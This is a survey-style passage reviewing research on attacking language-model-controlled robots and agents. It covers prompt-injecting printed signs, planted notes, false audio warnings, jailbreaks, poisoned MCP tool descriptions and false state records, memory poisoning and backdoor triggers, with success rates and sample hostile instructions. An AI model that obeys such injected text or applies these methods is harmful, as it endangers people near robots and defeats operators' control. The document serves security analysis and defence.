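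The team used just over a hundred images in total, with real street photographs for driving and simulator images for drones. They designed each sign on some of the images and tested it on others they had held back. The target models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-8B, a smaller model with public weights. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of images on which the model made the decision the attacker wanted.

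| Task | Model | No sign, new images | CHAI, new images | CHAI, design images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Landing | InternVL | 21.9% | 52.2% | 66.4% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| Driving | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% | 54.7% |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| Tracking | InternVL | 15.0% | 66.5% | 92.5% |

With GPT-4o, the signs worked almost as well on new images as on the ones CHAI had used to design them. InternVL was less affected, which the team attributes to GPT-4o reading text better. If so, improving a robot's ability to read text makes it easier to attack this way. The InternVL driving figure overstates the attack's effect, because the model chose the action the attacker wanted on a third of the new images even without a sign.

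The baseline was SceneTAP, an earlier method in which a model designs a sign for one particular image in a single attempt. On the design images, it reached 6.3% with GPT-4o and 26.5% with InternVL in the landing task, and 77.0% and 42.5% in the tracking task. With GPT-4o, CHAI's advantage was much smaller in tracking than in landing, perhaps because a false label on a car is enough there and the sign doesn't have to give an order. (The paper's introduction gives 95.5% for tracking, but its results table has no figure above 92.5%.)

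When CHAI designed a sign for a single landing image, the sign succeeded 84% of the time on that image but only 48% of the time on new ones. The team also flew a simulated drone towards the two roofs, so the view kept changing. The drone always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when the sign was present.

To find out whether wording or colour mattered more, Burbano and colleagues removed each part of the search in turn. In the landing task with GPT-4o, a poor phrase in optimised colours scored 6.3%, phrases from the shortlist in plain colours scored 25.5%, and the full method scored 72.8%. In the tracking task, shortlist phrases in plain colours scored 86.5%. They conclude that wording matters more, but that depends on how bad the poor phrase was. For landing and tracking, they took it from SceneTAP's failures. For driving,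 they picked a random phrase from CHAI's shortlist, and the scores for the two conditions were closer, at 58.3% and 66.2%.

### Printed signs on a small car

The fourth task used a real robot, a small car built to the Berkeley Autonomous Race Car design. A second car stood in its way, so the correct decision was to stop. The team printed the signs and fixed them to the second car or placed them beside it.

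GPT-4o's output was to drive on in 87.8% of cases when the sign was on the obstacle, 92.5% when it was to the side and 4.3% when there was no sign. The corresponding rates for InternVL were 54.3%, 42.1% and 17.4%. These rates are close to those in the driving images, so printing, poor light and lens distortion reduced the attack's success only slightly at this range.

These rates, however, measure bad decisions, not collisions. The team took photographs with the car's camera, varying the obstacle's position and the lighting, and recorded the model's command for each one. The paper doesn't give the number of photographs, and its error margins reach 18 percentage points.

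GPT-4o identified the danger in its explanations. In one, it described the obstacle and stated that moving forward could cause a collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

### Distance, angle and blur

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, measured the conditions under which a sign stops working. Their attacker knows less than CHAI's, having only the system's publicly known name and no access to the user's request or the deployed system. A language model writes candidate texts that address the robot by name, and a second model selects the ones it can read most reliably. An image model then estimates which part of the scene will get the most attention, and the attacker places the sign there.

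The team tested the signs on a ground vehicle in an office, on one floor of a building and on an outdoor road. A server received the camera images, used a model to choose an action such as turning or stopping, and drove the vehicle to match. The signs' overall success rate ranged from 80% to 98% across six models. The table shows averages across the six models for some of the conditions the team varied.

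| Condition | Average ASR | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre away | 93% | 81–99% |
| 3 metres | 77% | 50–89% |
| 5 metres | 23% | 5–36% |
| Facing the sign | 92% | 67–99% |
| 45° to one side | 71% | 53–82% |
| 60° to one side | 15% | 3–31% |
| Clear image | 92% | 67–99% |
| Heavy blur from rough ground | 41% | 25–55% |
| Daytime | 91% | 61–100% |
| Night | 86% | 55–97% |

Distance weakened the attack much more than darkness did. A distance of five metres offers little protection, though, because a vehicle driving towards a sign will soon be one metre from it, and a larger sign would work from further away. The paper calls the attack highly robust to viewing angle, which is true up to 45° but not at 60°.

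The success measure is also lenient because it counts any reply that contains the attacker's target word. A model that mentioned the word while declining to act on it would count as hijacked.

Both teams found that signs can work in languages that people nearby may not read. In Ling and colleagues' tests, how often this worked depended on the model. GPT-4o followed Chinese, French and Spanish signs 87–88% of the time, while GPT-4 Turbo followed English signs 98% of the time but signs in those three languages only 19–24% of the time.

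### Notes on a sorting table

An attacker may not need any of this optimisation. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) put plain printed notes in the workspace of a real robot arm, along with plastic fruit, vegetables and three baskets. Three models used overhead photographs to plan where to put a fruit, but the arm never moved. The team combined 20 hostile notes and one harmless one with three table layouts and three versions of the operator's command, and ran each combination ten times per model. That makes 5,670 trials but only 567 distinct cases, because the ten runs used the same photograph with the models' randomness set to zero and were therefore close to repeats.

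GPT-4o's plan matched the item and basket the attacker intended in 27.0% of attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash's in 29.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B's in 5.0%. The harmless note never had this effect.

Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked either. Notes that claimed the authority of the system, the operator or a safety rule succeeded in 57–80% of trials with GPT-4o and 63–80% with Gemini, but in at most 13% with Qwen. Notes that tried to replace the sorting rule succeeded only when the operator had stated a rule, and then in 38% of trials with Gemini and 20% with GPT-4o. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that an explicit rule gives the attacker something to overwrite. However, the command that included the rule also changed the task from a single placement to a sorting job, so the rule may not be the only cause.

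In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, and the paper describes the models as knowingly deferring to it. The models had clearly read the note, but the answer format put the explanation after the choice of basket, so it may only justify a choice already made.

The paper also argues that Qwen resisted mainly by overlooking the notes and complied whenever it mentioned one, but its own counts contradict the second claim. Qwen mentioned and rejected the note in 20.2% of the 1,710 failed attacks against it, or about 345 trials, and complied in 90. So it complied in about a fifth of the trials where it mentioned the note, compared with more than half for Gemini and about three quarters for GPT-4o. Qwen seems to have been better than the other two models at judging the notes, as well as more likely to overlook them.

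Software that covered all text in the photographs stopped every attack, but it would also keep a robot from reading a shelf number or a medicine label.

### Slow answers and false warnings

A sign can cause harm by delaying a robot's decision, even if the decision stays the same. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, searched for text that makes a model write a very long answer before the robot acts, since response time grows roughly in proportion to answer length. In tests with 3,000 road images and three models, the most effective text made responses up to 6.96 times slower, and a printed version made them up to 4.74 times slower. If a robot moves at one metre per second and normally takes a second to decide, a 4.74-fold slowdown would carry it almost four metres further before its next decision. Limiting answer length would cap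 the delay, but might cut the answer off before it named an action.

Other attacks aim to stop the robot. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026), Steinberg and Gal study short, believable safety warnings played near a robot's microphone. The model halts the robot because it is supposed to do so for a real warning, and the message contains no request it would normally refuse.

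Steinberg and Gal gave four models a generated picture of a home, a household task and a transcript that contained the warning, then recorded the action each model chose. The experiment used no robot or sound, and they limit their claims to the model's decisions. The speech test on the simulated wheeled robot did include transcribing a voice.

With the six most effective phrases, one warning stopped the robot in 38–74% of trials, depending on the model. Three different warnings stopped it in 79–98%, compared with 29–80% when one warning was repeated three times. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent confirmation of an emergency. That is sensible when the warnings come from separate sensors, but a transcript doesn't show that they all came from the same loudspeaker. Warnings about a fault inside the robot, which no camera could check, tended to work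 better than warnings about visible hazards.

Seven sets of standing instructions failed to solve the problem. An instruction to distrust all audio cut the average stop rate for the five most effective phrases from 67.6% to 11.7%, but all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Qwen3-VL stopped in only 10% of attacked trials, but in 88% it acknowledged the warning instead of continuing its task. The instruction itself caused some of this disruption, since the attack raised the total disruption rate by only 31.5 percentage points compared with trials without an attack.

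Separating the channels had a clearer benefit. When the operator's commands arrived as typed text and only the warning arrived as audio, single warnings stopped the robot in 2.2–3.9% of trials, averaged over all phrases and instructions, compared with 4.9–14.0% when both arrived as audio. A separate channel for the commands may have made the warning easier to discount. The paper attributes the difference to the special authority of audio, but the warning carried an audio label in every set-up, and only the way the commands arrived changed.

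### Jailbreaks through the user's own channel

Before any of this work, *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) introduced an automated language attack called RoboPAIR and used it on a real robot, the commercially sold Unitree Go2 robot dog. The researchers extracted the robot's hidden instructions, searched offline for prompts that made the model accept harmful requests, and read those prompts into the robot's phone app as voice commands. CHAI assumes that an attacker knows the hidden instructions, and this extraction makes that assumption more plausible.

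*BadRobot* (2024) used 277 malicious requests to test robots that run on language models. Jailbreaks written for chatbots mostly produced harmful text but no movement, so the researchers developed attacks specifically for robots. One of these attacks exploited a mismatch in which a model refuses a request in words but still outputs the commands to carry it out. Huang, V B and colleagues (2026) describe this mismatch in their survey, *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*.

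In both studies the attacker speaks as the user, so the success rates are weak evidence of what a stranger with a sign could do. Injection is harder in that a sign has to compete with a task from someone else, while a jailbreaker's text is the robot's task. But a jailbreaker also has to overcome the model's refusal to do harm, while the instruction on a sign can be as ordinary as driving on or using a different basket. A robot might therefore refuse every dangerous request and still follow such a sign, or accept those requests and never notice the sign.

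### From single decisions to longer tasks

Ling and colleagues tested their attack in two simulators and on the vehicle, a rare check on simulated results. At 45° to the sign, average success was 56% and 73% in the simulators and 71% on the vehicle. At 60°, it was 41% and 54% in the simulators but only 15% on the vehicle. Volunteers rated the text's legibility at 60° as three out of five in both settings, so legibility to people wouldn't have predicted the gap. The signs and scenes differed, but a simulator can evidently greatly understate how much an awkward camera angle hinders the attack.

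There is still little evidence from physical robots about attacks that use signs. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of attacks on wearable cameras, notes that most work on visual prompt injection uses digital images. The main tests on physical robots used a miniature car, one ground vehicle and an arm that stayed still. The models on the two vehicles date from 2024 or earlier. Each test scored one decision at a time, and none gave the model records of earlier sessions or access to external tools, so a sign could not affect the robot's work in later sessions.

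Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, simulated a mobile robot arm because, they point out, running a real one through several furnished rooms is beyond most academic budgets. Near other objects, they placed stickers that named the object the robot was looking for. The robot's vision system mislabelled those other objects and wrote the false labels into its map of the home, where they stayed after the stickers were out of view. The attack succeeded in 40 of 59 episodes (67.8%), and the robot often picked up the wrong object and delivered it.

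Iranmanesh and Liu could clearly attribute a failure to the attack in only 59 of 1,199 episodes, because the robot often failed without being attacked. They had also added the vulnerable recognition model themselves, since the robot's original one doesn't respond to written words. The map lasts only until the end of an episode, but until then the sticker can keep misleading the robot after it is out of sight.

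## False tool results and poisoned tool descriptions

The false labels that Iranmanesh and Liu's stickers left in the robot's map looked like ordinary entries to the planner. An attacker who controls one of the robot's tools can give the planner a false entry without printing a sticker. The tool's reply can contain an instruction or a false fact, and its description can contain an instruction that the planner reads before it calls any tool.

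### Three ways to misdirect one delivery

Chepuri and Srivastava's hospital robot has to take medicine along the public corridor to Station 101. Suppose an attacker controls the building-map service that the robot asks for directions, and the service returns a correct route followed by an instruction to leave all packages at Station 103. This is ordinary indirect prompt injection. A map reply should contain only data, so a filter that looks for commands could catch the added instruction.

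Suppose instead that the map service returns correct data but a door-status tool falsely reports that the corridor door is locked. The reply has the right format and contains no instruction, so a filter would have no reason to block it, and a well-designed robot would not ignore door reports. The planner therefore finds another route, through a private office that the operator's permission excludes. Detecting the false report requires a second source, such as a camera image of the open door.

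Or suppose the hospital installs a new skill for calling the lift. Its description includes directions for using the skill and an instruction to record video during every delivery, which the operator hasn't permitted either. The planner reads the descriptions of all its tools before it chooses one, so the instruction can take effect even on a delivery that doesn't require the lift.

Unlike a tool reply, the description returns with every new task for as long as the skill stays installed.

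### Instructions in tool replies

The evidence on instructions in tool replies comes from software agents. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave ten language models 65 tasks, such as searching for papers or finding a national park with hiking trails. The models used real tools connected through MCP, some of which the researchers had altered. Combinations of these tasks and tools made 2,000 attack cases. An attack counted as successful if it achieved its goal, such as changing a file in the agent's workspace.

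The table gives the success rates of three attacks on five of the models. One attack put the instruction in the tool's description. The other two put it in the tool's reply, one disguising it as a message from the user and the other as an error that the agent had to fix.

| Model | Instruction in description | Reply posing as the user | Reply posing as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
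| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 7.5% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 65.6% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 91.8% | 64.9% |
| Average of all ten | 20.2% | 45.7% | 39.2% |

GPT-5 almost never followed instructions in the disguised replies, but it followed nearly half of those in tool descriptions. GPT-4o-mini did the reverse. A model's resistance to one attack is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to the other. One possible reason is that the agent software puts tool descriptions in the system prompt, which models learn to follow, while newer models may have learned to ignore instructions in replies. The benchmark didn't test this explanation. GPT-5 also followed 30% of instructions that an uncompromised tool had retrieved from a poisoned document, though judging by the percentages, that attack was probably tested on only about 20 cases per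 model.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, because carrying out an attack also requires skilled tool use. The weaker models fit this pattern. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, completed 34% of the users' tasks under attack and carried out 20% of the attacks. GPT-5 is an exception, since it completed 84% of the tasks but carried out 37% of the attacks, which is below average. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

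False errors deserve particular attention in robots like Thea, whose planner relies on error messages to recover from failures.

### False facts instead of commands

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, tested what happens when the attacker gives the planner false facts and no command. They call the attack Environment State-Text Injection (ESTI). It targets the text that describes the world to the planner, which they write as

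S_t = ⟨O_t, R_t, Q_t, F_t⟩

Here O_t holds the objects and their attributes, such as a door marked as locked. R_t holds relations, such as the package being in the gripper. Q_t holds affordances (the actions an object allows) and rules about the current stage of the task. F_t holds feedback from earlier actions, such as a failed navigation call. The planner π combines this state with the user's instruction U to produce a plan, A_t = π(U, S_t).

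The attacker can rewrite some of the records in S_t, subject to the condition

I_θ ⊆ W(S_t) ∩ Rel(G_a, S_t)

where I_θ is the set of altered records, W(S_t) is everything the state can express, and Rel(G_a, S_t) is the part that bears directly on the attacker's goal, G_a. The attacker chooses the goal before the run and can't adjust it afterwards. The false records must keep the normal format, mention only objects that exist and actions the robot supports, and agree with one another. The attacker can't change the user's instruction, the model, the executor or the physical world. It can record a cup as being on the table when it is on the shelf, but it can't move the cup.

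Liu and colleagues don't specify how the attacker gets access to these records. They simulated a corrupted map, a perception error or false feedback by altering the text just before the planner read it. They didn't attack any real tool replies, so their results show what a false record does once the planner reads it, but not how easily an attacker could deliver one.

They ran the attack in three simulated settings. ProgPrompt, in the VirtualHome simulator, has a language model write household plans as programs. VoxPoser, in RLBench, plans the movements of a robot arm. The third setting was AI2-THOR, the household simulator that Nagaraja and colleagues also used. In one AI2-THOR example, the user asked for bread and the robot picked up a tomato.

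The researchers compared ESTI with five other attacks. One stated the same goal as a plain command and put it in the same part of the input. Another, EIRAD, added an adversarial suffix, and the other three were jailbreaks from *BadRobot*. An attack succeeded at the planning level if the plan adopted the attacker's goal, and at the execution level if the simulated world met that goal at the end. Both rates count only tasks that the robot completed when it was not under attack, which were between 25% and 70% of tasks. The published percentages are consistent with 150 tasks per setting, so each rate rests on roughly 38 to 105 tasks. The researchers ran each condition three times and averaged the results.

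| Planning model | Setting | Plain command, planning | ESTI, planning | ESTI, execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ProgPrompt | 66.2% | 100.0% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | VoxPoser | 86.8% | 97.4% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | AI2-THOR | 88.5% | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | ProgPrompt | 50.9% | 98.2% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | VoxPoser | 81.0% | 91.4% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | AI2-THOR | 6.7% | 47.6% | 34.3% |
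| Qwen-3.6-Plus | ProgPrompt | 28.9% | 91.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | VoxPoser | 67.7% | 100.0% | 48.4% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | AI2-THOR | 5.8% | 100.0% | 50.5% |

The paper's abstract reports that ESTI improved attack success by up to 89.32% at the planning level and 43.69% at the execution level. Both figures are percentage-point differences for Qwen-3.6-Plus in AI2-THOR. At the planning level, ESTI succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 10.68% for the best of the other attacks. At the execution level, it succeeded 50.49% of the time, compared with 6.80%. The margin was often much smaller. With the same model in VoxPoser, ESTI led the best alternative by 3.2 points in planning and 1.6 points in execution, the latter a difference of one task.

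### Why a false fact can succeed where a command fails

A command placed among the state records conflicts with the user's request, so the planner has to choose between them. A false fact leaves the request unchanged but changes which way of carrying it out seems right. For example, the robot that takes the medicine through a private office is still trying to reach Station 101. In ESTI, the false record also replaces the true one, so the planner has nothing to compare it with.

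In the AI2-THOR results, GPT-5.6-luna and Qwen-3.6-Plus adopted the attacker's goal in only 6–7% of cases when it arrived as a plain command, but false facts succeeded in 48% and 100% of cases, respectively. Training these models to refuse stray commands would probably not have protected either of them from the false facts.

However, a planner that acts on a false record is working as intended, as the simulated TurtleBot3 was when it stopped for false range readings. The planning-level rates near 100% are therefore weak evidence about language models in particular. Some of ESTI's records are also close to instructions, because Q_t includes rules about which step comes next. Liu and colleagues don't report results separately for each type of record, so it isn't clear how much of the success came from records that only state facts.

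They did remove parts of the attack to see which ones mattered. The figures for the full attack match DeepSeek-V4-Pro in AI2-THOR.

| Version of ESTI | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| Without a last-minute refresh of object names and preconditions | 98.1% | 44.2% |
| Without consistency between altered records | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Without matching each false fact to the right kind of record | 12.5% | 6.7% |

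The refresh mattered little because the researchers had already discarded goals that the robot couldn't carry out, but the other two changes mattered a great deal. A false fact in the wrong kind of record was far less effective than a plain command, which succeeded 88.5% of the time in this setting. An attacker therefore needs to know the robot's record format, and may need to control several records at once. If the attacker has compromised only the door-status tool, a camera or a map from another supplier might expose the lie, although the experiment didn't include such independent sources.

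ESTI's advantage over the plain command in ProgPrompt may come partly from text that disturbs the planner less, which weakens the comparison between facts and commands. As a control, the researchers inserted harmless text that matched each attack in length and style. The text matched to the plain command cut DeepSeek's accuracy on the user's task from 45% to 18%, while the text matched to ESTI left it at 46%.

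False facts also changed the robot's behaviour less than plain commands did. In ProgPrompt with DeepSeek, ESTI scored 3.01 and the plain command 4.59 on a measure of how far the sequence of actions departed from normal, even though ESTI reached the attacker's goal more often. A monitor that looks for unusual action sequences could easily miss the more successful attack.

### Hijacked plans that fail in execution

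Averaged over the three settings, ESTI's success rate fell from 99.1% in planning to 45.8% in execution with DeepSeek, from 79.1% to 46.4% with GPT-5.6-luna, and from 97.0% to 47.8% with Qwen. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to missing steps, unreachable objects, unmet preconditions and the limits of the simulators. For example, a plan to put a cup in a cupboard fails if it leaves out opening the door.

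The gap between planning and execution is weak protection, because the same robots often fail at legitimate tasks too. In AI2-THOR, GPT-5.6-luna completed 70% of ordinary tasks, and its execution rate under attack was 72% of its planning rate. For DeepSeek in ProgPrompt, the figures were 45% and 47%. The comparison isn't exact, because the attack figures exclude tasks that the robot couldn't do in the first place. Still, it suggests that many of these attacks failed because the robots weren't capable enough, and that a more capable robot would carry out more of them. Even a failed attack can do harm, since the medicine may not be delivered.

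In Nagaraja and colleagues' simulated kitchen, by contrast, the simulator executed almost every hostile action the LLaMAR robots attempted. The results differ partly because a share of attempted actions leaves out the steps a robot never reached, while ESTI's execution rate requires the robot to complete the whole goal. If each action succeeds 90% of the time, a plan of seven actions succeeds only 48% of the time.

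The planners' designs also differ. LLaMAR's Actor picks one action at a time and can go only to objects it has already found, which probably prevents many impossible attempts. ProgPrompt writes its plan as a program, so one wrong assumption may spoil the steps that follow. The hostile goals also differed in difficulty, since breaking a mug takes little skill once the robot is next to it. The simulator alone can't explain the difference, because both studies used AI2-THOR. Running both planners on the same hostile goals would help separate these explanations, but nobody has done so.

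Liu and colleagues also tried ESTI on a real humanoid robot. The user asked the robot to follow a set route once and return to the start. Given false state text, the robot left the route partway and walked towards a computer. It sent no camera images to the planner, so the researchers wrote both the accurate and the false descriptions of the room by hand. The trial shows that a false description can change where a physical robot walks, but not that an attacker could get that description past the robot's own sensors. The paper doesn't report the number of attempts or a success rate.

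### Instructions that arrive before any call

In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of the user's application that connects to it. *Jumping the line*, an April 2025 post by the security company Trail of Bits, explains that when the client connects, it asks the server for a list of its tools and adds their descriptions to the model's context. Approval prompts apply only when the model calls a tool, and by then a hostile description may already have influenced the model's plan.

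MCP also keeps servers from communicating directly with each other. Trail of Bits points out that this isolation doesn't help much if one server's tool description can cause the model to misuse another server's tool. On the delivery robot, text in the lift skill's description could change how the planner uses the camera, even though the two aren't connected.

In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues tested seven applications with MCP clients for *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026). They connected each application to a hostile server and tried four poisoned tool descriptions, which aimed to make the model read private files, log the user's activity, display a deceptive link, or download and run a script. They rated each result "safe" if the application prevented the attack, "partial" if the attack worked with warnings or limits,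 and "unsafe" if it succeeded without detection.

| Application | Read files | Log activity | Deceptive link | Run script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
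| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

The paper summarises these results as success rates from 0% for Claude Desktop to 100% for Cursor. Each percentage is out of only four attacks, and the 0% counts a partial result as a failed attack. The script test is also doubtful evidence of poisoning because, according to the notes on it, Cursor and Cline ran the script "when explicitly instructed". Gemini CLI and Claude Code had safe results in the link test because they run in a text terminal, where the researchers found that the attack couldn't create a clickable link.

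Huang and colleagues meant to hold the model constant across applications, but their list of versions shows that they used several. Cursor used its default selection, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Langflow used Claude Opus 4. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue were protected in the file-reading test because the model itself refused. The surrounding software also seems to matter, since Claude Code did worse on that test than Claude Desktop with the same model. Five of the seven applications did not check tool descriptions when the user added a tool, and the other two checked them only partially.

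Approval prompts in Claude Desktop and Cline showed the values the model was about to send, but they helped less than they might have because users had to scroll sideways to read long values. A ward nurse supervising a delivery robot would have even less opportunity to inspect each call.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, measured attacks that can work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, banking and travel tasks and 76 tools. They poisoned about 40% of the tools, choosing ones that agents rarely use, and targeted sensitive tools such as the one that sends money. With GPT-4o-mini, 10.3% of the attacks succeeded. The rate rose to 19.6% when they poisoned four frequently used tools and added a decoy that resembled the target. The agents still completed most of their tasks, so a user who checked only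 the result might not notice the attack.

Their defence, Tool-Guard, reviews each proposed call before execution, checking whether the call fits the user's request and the steps so far, and whether its details come from the request or from earlier tool replies. The checker never sees the tool descriptions, so they can't influence it directly. If a call fails either check, Tool-Guard moves that tool to a separate list, and the planner considers the two lists separately. In repeated tests with three models, average attack success was between 0.4% and 1.5%. Tasks took about 3.7 times as long, which might be acceptable before a robot sets off but not while it is approaching a person.

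The second check might not stop false facts. If the door-status tool falsely reports that the corridor is locked, an earlier tool reply supports the detour through the private office. Shi and colleagues designed Tool-Guard for poisoned descriptions and didn't test it against false replies.

Poisoned descriptions are also harder to recognise because legitimate robot tools can have instructions in their descriptions. Thea's tool descriptions, for example, contain instructions that the planner must obey, so a scanner that rejected every description containing instructions would reject them too. Shi and colleagues note a similar problem with descriptions that mention other tools, since a bank transfer may legitimately require an identity check first. A malicious instruction such as "Record video before each delivery" could look like the same kind of requirement.

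### Robots connected through MCP

The results for poisoned tool descriptions come from desktop applications and software benchmarks. None of these experiments tested such a description on a robot, simulated or real. Thea shows that a robot's planner can receive its tools in MCP's format, but Wang and colleagues didn't attack it.

*AgentRob* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group at Peking University, connected an online forum to two physical robots, a Unitree Go2 robot dog and a Unitree G1 humanoid. A user gives a robot a command by mentioning it in a post. A software agent checks the forum every 30 seconds by default, and a language model extracts any command addressed to that robot. A second model, which can also process images, turns the command into calls to simple functions such as moving or waving. When the robot has finished, the agent posts a report.

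MCP has a smaller role in this system than the paper's abstract suggests. It provides eight tools for reading the forum, writing to it and managing accounts. The robots receive their movement commands through Unitree's software kit instead. The forum agent can also read posts without MCP, through the forum's ordinary programming interface.

AgentRob makes it hard to separate instructions from data, because the robot is supposed to obey text it retrieves from a forum. An attacker who can post there doesn't need to disguise a command. The published algorithm checks whether a post mentions the robot and passes its content to the model, but doesn't check who wrote it. Liu and colleagues recommend special accounts for robot operators, a filter for dangerous commands, limits on how often people can send commands, and physical boundaries with a hardware emergency stop. Restricting who can post would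 help, though a trusted operator who quoted a stranger's message might still pass on a command inside it. The paper's full title refers to hijacked robots, but the paper reports no attacks and no success rates for ordinary commands.

A bridge between ROS and MCP would connect the planner to the hardware more directly by presenting a robot's topics and services as MCP tools. If these included the wheel controls, a poisoned description from an unrelated server would be in the same context as the tool that drives the robot. If that description led the planner to send a drive command, the wheels would accept it under ROS 2's default settings. This is an inference from how ROS and MCP work, and none of these experiments measured how often such an attack would succeed.

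## Experiments on poisoned memory

A false memory can remain after its source is gone because the robot keeps its own copy, whereas a poisoned tool description stops working once someone removes the tool.

A false note about Station 103 can misdirect a package weeks later only if the robot stores the note (writing), recalls it during a later task (retrieval) and acts on it (use).

### Writing, retrieval and use

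Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe an agent's memory with two formulas. When session t ends, the agent updates its memory:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

Here M_t is the memory after session t, and τ_t is the record of that session, which includes the user's request, the agent's actions, what it observed and its final answer. U is whatever the memory system does with the record, such as extracting facts, summarising or merging entries. Before a session starts, the agent looks up what it may need:

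c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the user's new request, ρ is the retrieval method and c_t is the text it returns, which goes into the model's input alongside the request.

The attacker adds text to one observation in one session. Because that observation is part of τ_t, U may carry some version of the text into memory. The text can then reappear in c_t in any later session without further action by the attacker.

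The following numbers are illustrative and come from no experiment. Suppose the delivery robot stores the false note with probability 0.8. If it has stored the note, it retrieves it for a given later delivery with probability 0.6, and if it has retrieved the note, it obeys it with probability 0.5. The chance that a given later delivery goes to the wrong station is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24.

Memory also gives the attacker repeated chances. Once the robot has stored the note, each delivery goes wrong with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the deliveries are independent, the chance that at least one of ten goes wrong is 0.8 × (1 − 0.7^10), or about 0.78.

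This multiplication is valid only if each rate comes from cases that passed the previous stage. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four published attacks on four memory systems. Rewording the attacker's text to make it easier to retrieve lowered the share that agents stored from 59.4% to 47.3%. The retrieval rate was 93.1% when the researchers put the text straight into memory, but 77.9% after the memory system had rewritten it. Multiplying the two higher figures gives 55% for the first two stages, while the two lower ones give 37%, so testing each stage separately can exaggerate the danger.

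### Poisoned records in driving and household agents

The two experiments closest to robots date from 2024. In both, the attacker adds records directly to the agent's memory, so the experiments test how the agent retrieves and uses those records but not how it would come to store them.

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked three agents, including Agent-Driver, a driving agent with a memory of about 23,000 past experiences. Agent-Driver computes an embedding of the current situation, retrieves the experiences with the most similar embeddings, and gives them to a language model as examples. The researchers added 20 records, less than 0.1% of the memory, that demonstrated a harmful action such as a sudden stop.

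Each of these records also contained a trigger phrase of six tokens. Chen and colleagues searched for a phrase that minimised

L_uni + λL_cpt

where L_uni falls as queries containing the phrase move away from ordinary queries in the embedding space, L_cpt falls as they move closer to one another, and λ sets the balance between the two. The phrase also had to read fairly naturally and lead the model to the harmful action. A query with the phrase then tends to retrieve the poisoned records, and a query without it doesn't. On ordinary queries, the attack lowered the driving agent's accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points.

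The researchers tested the driving agent with two language models and two types of retriever. In 78–84% of tests, every record the agent retrieved was poisoned. When that happened, the model chose the attacker's action 65–95% of the time. Between 55% and 60% of all tests ended in the harm the attacker wanted, such as a collision. The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval rate, but the end-to-end rate averaged over all three agents was about 63%.

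Even the end-to-end rate is hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't report how often the same harm occurred without an attack. With a weaker attack in the comparison, all the retrieved examples were poisoned in only 18.5% of driving tests, yet 37.8% of tests ended in harm. One or two poisoned examples among good ones may be enough to cause a collision, or some of the collisions may have happened anyway.

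The trigger also limits the attacker, because the phrase has to appear in a later query. A note planted in a delivery robot's memory would stay inactive until the operator happened to say the phrase or the robot read it somewhere.

*Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework called BALD, in which the attacker fine-tunes a language model for driving or housework, builds in a backdoor that responds to certain trigger words, and publishes the model for others to use. The attacker then adds records to the robot's knowledge base. Each record accurately describes a particular scene but contains the trigger words. When the robot encounters a similar scene, it retrieves the record, and the trigger words reach the model. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the request, but the robot must be using the backdoored model.

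In a highway simulator, the planted record described a red Mazda with its hazard lights on, and the attack caused a wrong lane change in 95–100% of tests across three models. In a second driving test, based on the nuScenes dataset, the record described a grey rubbish bin. The attack succeeded in only 35.5% of tests with each model because the system often failed to retrieve the record of such an ordinary scene, but it worked every time the system retrieved the record. In a household simulator, the attack made a robot put a knife on a bed in 100% of tests. The robot completed 40% of its ordinary tasks, the same share as when its model had no backdoor.

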